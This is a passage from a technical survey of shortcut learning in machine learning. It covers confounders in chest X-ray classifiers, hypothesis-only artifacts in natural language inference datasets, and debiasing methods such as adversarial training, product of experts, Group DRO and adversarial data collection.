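| Group DRO | 98.6 | 97.8 | 70.2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 98.2 | 94.6 | 67.3 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 50.5 |
| Specialist teacher | 37.2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Trained without the shortcut | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

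Group DRO and Just Train Twice hardly helped, except against the moving square. When the link was weakened to 75%, they reduced the gap for both kinds of square but still not for noise. The teacher did much better, but the comparison favours it because Boland and colleagues ran the two group methods with their published settings and did not tune them to these data, although both depend heavily on tuning. The teacher also supplied knowledge from hundreds of clean X-rays. Refitting the last layer of a standard network on those images, as DFR does, would have been a fairer comparison.

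The last row shows that the measure is also imperfect. A network trained without the noise still had a gap of 40.9 points on skin photographs, probably because noise damages the texture the network uses.

Boland and colleagues left out the two group methods when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, because there were no counterexamples to emphasize. The teacher still worked in this setting. After training with the noise shortcut, the student scored an AUC of 0.733 on external X-rays, compared with 0.461 for a standard network trained with the same shortcut and 0.737 for a network trained without it.

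The type of shortcut also affected how much the standard network learned about the disease. After training with a perfect moving square, it reached an AUC of 0.704 on X-rays without squares, not far below the 0.754 of a network trained without the shortcut. It had learned much of the core feature but did not use it when a square was available, so a late correction might have been enough. After training with noise, the network scored 0.491, no better than guessing, and had apparently not learned the core feature at all.

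### Shortcuts spread across the image

None of these clinical studies uses an opponent that selects evidence, so Morgana's likely performance on X-rays can only be inferred. The pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH would give her many counterexamples, since 27,881 Mount Sinai X-rays had no pneumonia label. She could send Arthur the metal token from any of those X-rays that showed one.

In these data, the hospital is better evidence of pneumonia than the lungs are. If the classes have equal weight, a mark that identifies Mount Sinai has a precision of about 0.82 for pneumonia. Ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, while the trained network reached only 0.733 and 0.805 when separating sick from healthy patients within one hospital. Merlin and Arthur would probably make fewer errors by exchanging signs of the hospital than patches of lung. Equalizing pneumonia rates across hospitals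 would remove this advantage, but that requires hospital labels.

Hiding pixels also works poorly against a diffuse shortcut. If a scanner leaves its texture across the whole image, every patch of lung that Merlin sends carries that texture, and Morgana cannot show Arthur one without the other. Masks have the same limitation. Janizek and colleagues found that pixels throughout the X-ray, including those inside the lungs, helped a network identify the view. A penalty on everything outside the lungs would discourage the use of text and tokens but leave the signal inside the lungs intact.

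Explanations can still help to expose diffuse shortcuts if auditors compare them across whole datasets instead of inspecting single heatmaps. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide each image into regions and rank them by their influence on three networks: the one under audit, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex. If the audited network's ranking follows the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced network's ranking would suggest, the audited network may be using sex. The method distinguished local from diffuse shortcuts, including sex in chest X-rays and brain scans, where people cannot easily see the relevant features. It needs sex labels, and it measures correlation between rankings rather than testing reliance directly.

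### Confounders that carry diagnostic information

Removing a confounder can also remove useful information. Sicker patients often get AP X-rays, so the view may help predict pneumonia at a particular hospital. Janizek and colleagues suggest that this is why their adversary lowered the internal AUC. They also note that pneumonia is partly a clinical diagnosis and that the labels may reflect what doctors knew about the patient as well as what the X-ray showed. When they made the score independent of age instead of view, the external AUC did not improve (0.695, compared with 0.703 for standard training). They had expected this because they saw no reason for the link between age and pneumonia to differ between hospitals.

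Their opponent enforces a strict form of independence. If pneumonia is present in 3.9% of PA and 2.1% of AP patients, a flawless classifier must give more high scores to PA patients, which the opponent penalizes. A milder requirement would make the score independent of the view only among patients with the same diagnosis:

$$s \perp v \mid y \quad\text{instead of}\quad s \perp v.$$

A flawless classifier meets the milder condition, but a realistic one may violate it for good reasons. For example, AP patients may have more severe pneumonia, which is easier to see.

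Whether to remove such a confounder depends on how doctors will use the score. If the link between age and a disease is stable, age is not a spurious feature, and a system that works alone should probably use it. But if the score includes age, a doctor who also takes age into account could count it twice. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 20 for an average patient, one patient's age multiplies them by 4, and the signs in the image multiply them by 3. The correct probability is then 38%. If the classifier's score already includes age and the doctor, not knowing this, multiplies by 4 again, the estimate becomes 71%.

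A chest drain is good evidence of a pneumothorax in almost any hospital, so a classifier that uses it can be accurate everywhere. But a drain is a treatment, so it is useless for finding patients who have not yet been treated. Whether a classifier should use a feature like this depends on which patients it is meant to find, and neither a stable correlation nor a high AUC on external data can settle that.

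## Evidence from natural language inference

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The two largest datasets from the early years of this research are SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MultiNLI, the MNLI of the UNMASK tests. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The instructions for SNLI gave them this example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

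| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

### Clues in the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the few habits that workers relied on when they had to invent many hypotheses quickly. For entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or removed a number. For neutral, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "sad". For contradiction, they added a negation or wrote that the people in the photograph were asleep. Even "cat" became associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

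The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Even the words that best predict a label are rare, so no single word identifies the label for much of the dataset.

### Reading half the input

The correct label should depend on both sentences. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier this way. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. Their results include:

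| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI, Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, Poliak and colleagues | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR (who did what in an event) | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail (school science) | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK (rewritten captions) | 56.9% | 56.9% |

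The hypothesis-only network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SPR, it also beat the best published result for models that read both the premise and the hypothesis.

This audit exposes artifacts before anyone trains a full model. It needs no list of suspected words and no counterexamples, so it would work even if a clue matched the label every time. Exposing artifacts does require outside knowledge, which here comes from the definition of the task, since it implies that the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. That assumption is not always right. One SciTail hypothesis is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a classifier that recognizes this as true is using world knowledge, which Poliak and colleagues accept may be a legitimate part of understanding language.

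The audit also cannot show that a full model relies on the clues. Gururangan and colleagues investigated this by splitting the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that used only the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the hard pairs, so the full models must also have used other evidence, presumably from the premise.

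Deleting the easy pairs from the training data to remove spurious features can create new ones. For example, deleting every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels instead.

### An opponent that reads only the hypothesis

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, turned the audit into an adversary. They start from the idea that a model should be able to predict the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$, which it cannot do by looking for clues in the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

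$$\log p(P\mid y,H) = \log p(y\mid P,H) - \log p(y\mid H) + \log p(P\mid H).$$

They treat the last term as a constant. The remaining terms reward the model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalize it when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9. If a hypothesis-only classifier gives it 0.85, the difference between the first two terms is only 0.06. If that classifier instead gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, the difference is 0.99.

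The hypothesis-only classifier is an opponent that predicts the ordinary task label from the network's representation of the hypothesis, and gradient reversal trains the network to make it fail. It therefore needs no labels for the shortcut, unlike the opponents that remove information about gender or X-ray view.

An experiment on artificial data shows what this opponent can do in principle. The premise and the hypothesis each started with "a" or "b", and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. In training, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c", and no other hypothesis did. A standard model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. With a strong enough opponent, the model scored 100%.

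The training data contained no counterexamples, so Morgana could not have exposed this shortcut. The hypothesis-only opponent succeeded because its designers had assumed that the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label. Removing the "c" also lost no useful information, since the first letter of the hypothesis is uninformative without the premise. In Waterbirds, by contrast, hiding the background from an opponent also hides much of the bird.

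On real data the effects were much smaller. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other test sets. The opponent raised accuracy on nine, left one unchanged and lowered two. The table shows some of these results, with the majority baselines from Poliak and colleagues:

| Test set | Standard | With opponent | Stronger opponent | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 52.5% | 59.0% | 58.7% | 65.4% |
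| SICK | 25.6% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 56.9% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 50.9% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 45.9% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | 58.1% | 57.7% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SNLI, hard pairs | 68.0% | 66.3% | 63.8% | – |

The largest gains came on SPR, SICK and FN+, where the model still did worse than always guessing the same label would. The model could make gains like these by changing how often it chose each label, without getting better at inference. The hard SNLI pairs are a more direct test because they resemble the training data but have fewer spurious clues, and the opponent lowered accuracy on them. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that these pairs may still contain artifacts. They also chose the opponent's settings separately for each test set, using labelled validation data from the same source.

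### Why the clues remain after the opponent fails

By the end of training, the adversary could no longer predict the label well. To test whether clues to the label remained, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, froze the network and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its representations. The new classifier did almost as well as one trained on representations from a network that had no adversary.

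For example, suppose the network marks negation with +1 in one of the 2,048 numbers that represent a hypothesis, and the opponent has learned that +1 means "contradiction". The network can defeat the opponent by switching to −1, but the information is still there, and a new classifier can easily learn the reversed code. Some of the information also comes from the network's input word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Even a network with random weights preserved enough of it for a hypothesis-only classifier to reach 63.3%.

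Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used up to 20 opponents at once, so that a code has to fool all of them. If $L$ is the loss of the main classifier and $L_i$ that of opponent $i$, the network minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i.$$

They then froze the network and trained 20 new classifiers to recover the label from the hypothesis. The table shows the accuracy of the best one when 256, 512 or 2,048 numbers represent each sentence:

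| Opponents during training | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 53% |

Adding more linear opponents removed more of the clues, especially from large representations, but a linear classifier still recovered the label more often than the 34% expected from guessing. After the model trained against ten linear opponents, a non-linear classifier recovered the label 66% of the time, as often as a linear one did when the model trained with no opponent. Using non-linear opponents reduced this only to 62%.

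The ensemble raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points across 13 test sets, compared with 1.6 for a single opponent. However, two of those sets, SPR and FN+, accounted for about 80% of the total gain, and the model again scored below the majority baseline on both. The ensemble raised accuracy on the hard SNLI pairs by 1.7 points.

A rival method, *product of experts*, gained 4.2 points on the hard pairs without trying to remove anything from the representation. It multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only model during training, then discards the hypothesis-only model. If the main model is undecided between the three labels and the hypothesis-only model gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the product is also 0.9, which leaves an error of only 0.1 for the main model to learn from. If both models are undecided, the error is 0.67. The main model therefore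 learns mostly from pairs that the clues do not settle. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points on the ordinary SNLI test set, where the clues still help. This drop may be avoidable, since *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports SNLI accuracy 0.2 points higher with the method than without it.

A model can apparently encode a clue more clearly while relying on it less, as with the patient's sex in the X-ray experiments. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder a method pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more easily they could extract the bias from its representations. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same for every method it tested except its own. These results are evidence against Stacey and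 colleagues' earlier argument that models generalize better because clues are removed from the representation.

### Negation groups and human explanations

Group DRO can target one clue directly. Sagawa and colleagues divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailment with a negation, still had 1,521 training pairs, so there were many counterexamples. With early stopping, Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for standard training, and an average accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 82.8%. Without early stopping, Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy by less than a point, because BERT had memorized nearly all the training pairs.

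In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava used the same division to compare other methods. Product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 71.3% and RoBERTa's from 71.3% to 77.0%. Just Train Twice made almost no difference to either. Refitting only the last layer lowered BERT's score to 37.9% but barely changed RoBERTa's. The worst group had only 87 test pairs, so a single pair changes the score by more than a percentage point. Three methods tied at 77.0% on RoBERTa.

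Human explanations cover more than one clue. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used a version of SNLI in which annotators had explained each label. One premise describes a dog swimming, and the hypothesis puts a dog asleep in bed. The annotator explained that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, which marks "dog" in both sentences, "swims" and "sleeping". BERT's *attention weights* determine how much each word contributes to a given step of its computation. Training added a penalty for the distance between these weights and a target:

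$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i (a_{hi}-d_i)^2.$$

Here $a_{hi}$ is the weight that part $h$ of the network's last attention layer gives to word $i$, and $H$ is the number of supervised parts. The marked words share the target weight equally, so $d_i$ is 0.25 for each of the four marked words in the example.

Over 25 runs, average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 79.4% to 80.2% on the hard pairs, with gains of just under a point on MultiNLI. Shuffling the targets among the words reduced accuracy to below that of standard training, so the benefit came from the content of the explanations. The benefit is still small for a method that used explanations for about 550,000 training pairs.

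One reason may be that the same word can be both a spurious clue and genuine evidence. In counts by Belinkov and colleagues, 88% of SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions. The explanation rightly marks this word, because sleeping does conflict with swimming. The model should ignore the word's link to the label when the premise is irrelevant, but marking words cannot express that. A mask over the background of a bird photograph avoids this problem because the bird and the background occupy different pixels.

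### A shortcut that needs both sentences

The hypothesis-only audit, whether done by a classifier or an opponent, can't detect shortcuts that depend on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. For example, a model might assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from the same words. It would correctly infer "The actor paid the judge" from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also wrongly infer it from "The actor was paid by the judge".

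McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set to catch it, along with two narrower versions. One assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and the other that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it. Counterexamples exist in MultiNLI but are rare:

| Shortcut | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
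| Shared words | 2,158 | 261 |
| Unbroken run of words | 1,274 | 72 |
| Complete phrase or clause | 1,004 | 58 |

Even these 261 counterexamples are weaker than they look, because the premise in 133 of them contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks. A model can fit those cases by learning a second shortcut based on negation while still relying on the first.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got every example wrong when the subject and object were swapped. Linguists who had not seen the test scored 97%.

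HANS can also be used to test whether correcting one artifact helps with another. Neither of the two teams that trained models against hypothesis-only opponents tested them on HANS. The human explanations, which did not target shared words, raised BERT's HANS score from 56.8% to 58.4%. This gain is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the seven test sets compared.

McCoy and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. Most models then did very well on HANS. When they left out some sentence types, BERT learned from the others to handle omitted sentences that begin with an adverb such as "probably". But it scored 0% on omitted passive sentences whose correct label was entailment. The training data still contained passives with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means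 "no entailment".

### People as the opponent

A human adversary can write new counterexamples instead of relying on those already in a dataset. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to fool a model. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, saw the model's prediction, and tried again until the model was wrong or the attempts ran out. Other people then checked the label. These human checks solve the problem that made Alavi's learned adversary fail, where the validator accepted edits that had erased the animal.

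After each round, the new pairs joined the training data for the next target model:

| Round | Target | New training pairs | Share of attempts with a confirmed error | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The third round added news, fiction and other genres. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell further, to 6.9%.

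Every test pair had fooled the target of its round, which raises the question of whether the workers had found general weaknesses or only that model's faults. Testing other models on the same pairs gives a partial answer. The scores date from 2019 and describe models that are now far out of date:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
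| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, with rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| RoBERTa, with rounds 1 and 2 added (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, with all rounds added | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa, trained on the same data as BERT, correctly labeled nearly half of the first-round pairs that had fooled BERT, so many of those errors were specific to BERT. But RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI, so its errors on the rest exposed a weakness that the two models shared. On the third-round pairs, BERT did better than the stronger RoBERTa that the workers had targeted, but no better than guessing. BERT and RoBERTa are also closely related, so a weakness they share might not extend to a different kind of model.

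A general weakness in a model is not necessarily a shortcut. Nie and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sets of pairs that each isolate one difficulty. Compared with training on older data, training with the new data raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numbers and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Accuracy barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), although Nie and colleagues state that the new data helped particularly with all four. Numbers and quantities appeared in 38% of the first-round pairs they analysed. The workers who wrote the pairs earned a bonus for any confirmed error, so they had no particular reason to look for shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

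The collection also replaced old clues in the hypotheses with new ones. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on the new test sets. A hypothesis-only model trained on the new data scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds. In the last two rounds, even the full model in the last row of the table scored only about two points higher than a hypothesis-only model with the same training data.

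### Inference data written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses in place of crowd workers, but their hypotheses contain stronger clues to the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested three recreations of part of SNLI, each written by a different language model. Hypothesis-only BERT classifiers reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on these datasets, compared with 67–69% for earlier classifiers on the human-written SNLI. Part of this gap may reflect BERT's greater strength. Another likely reason is that many workers with different habits wrote SNLI, while one model wrote each new dataset.

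Mixing data from several language models may not help much. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. An audit can reveal these patterns before training with little effort, but the harm they cause is less certain. The 2025 paper cites earlier work in which classifiers kept using the premise even though the hypothesis alone would have given them high accuracy, and it does not establish how much the new clues would harm a model trained on them.
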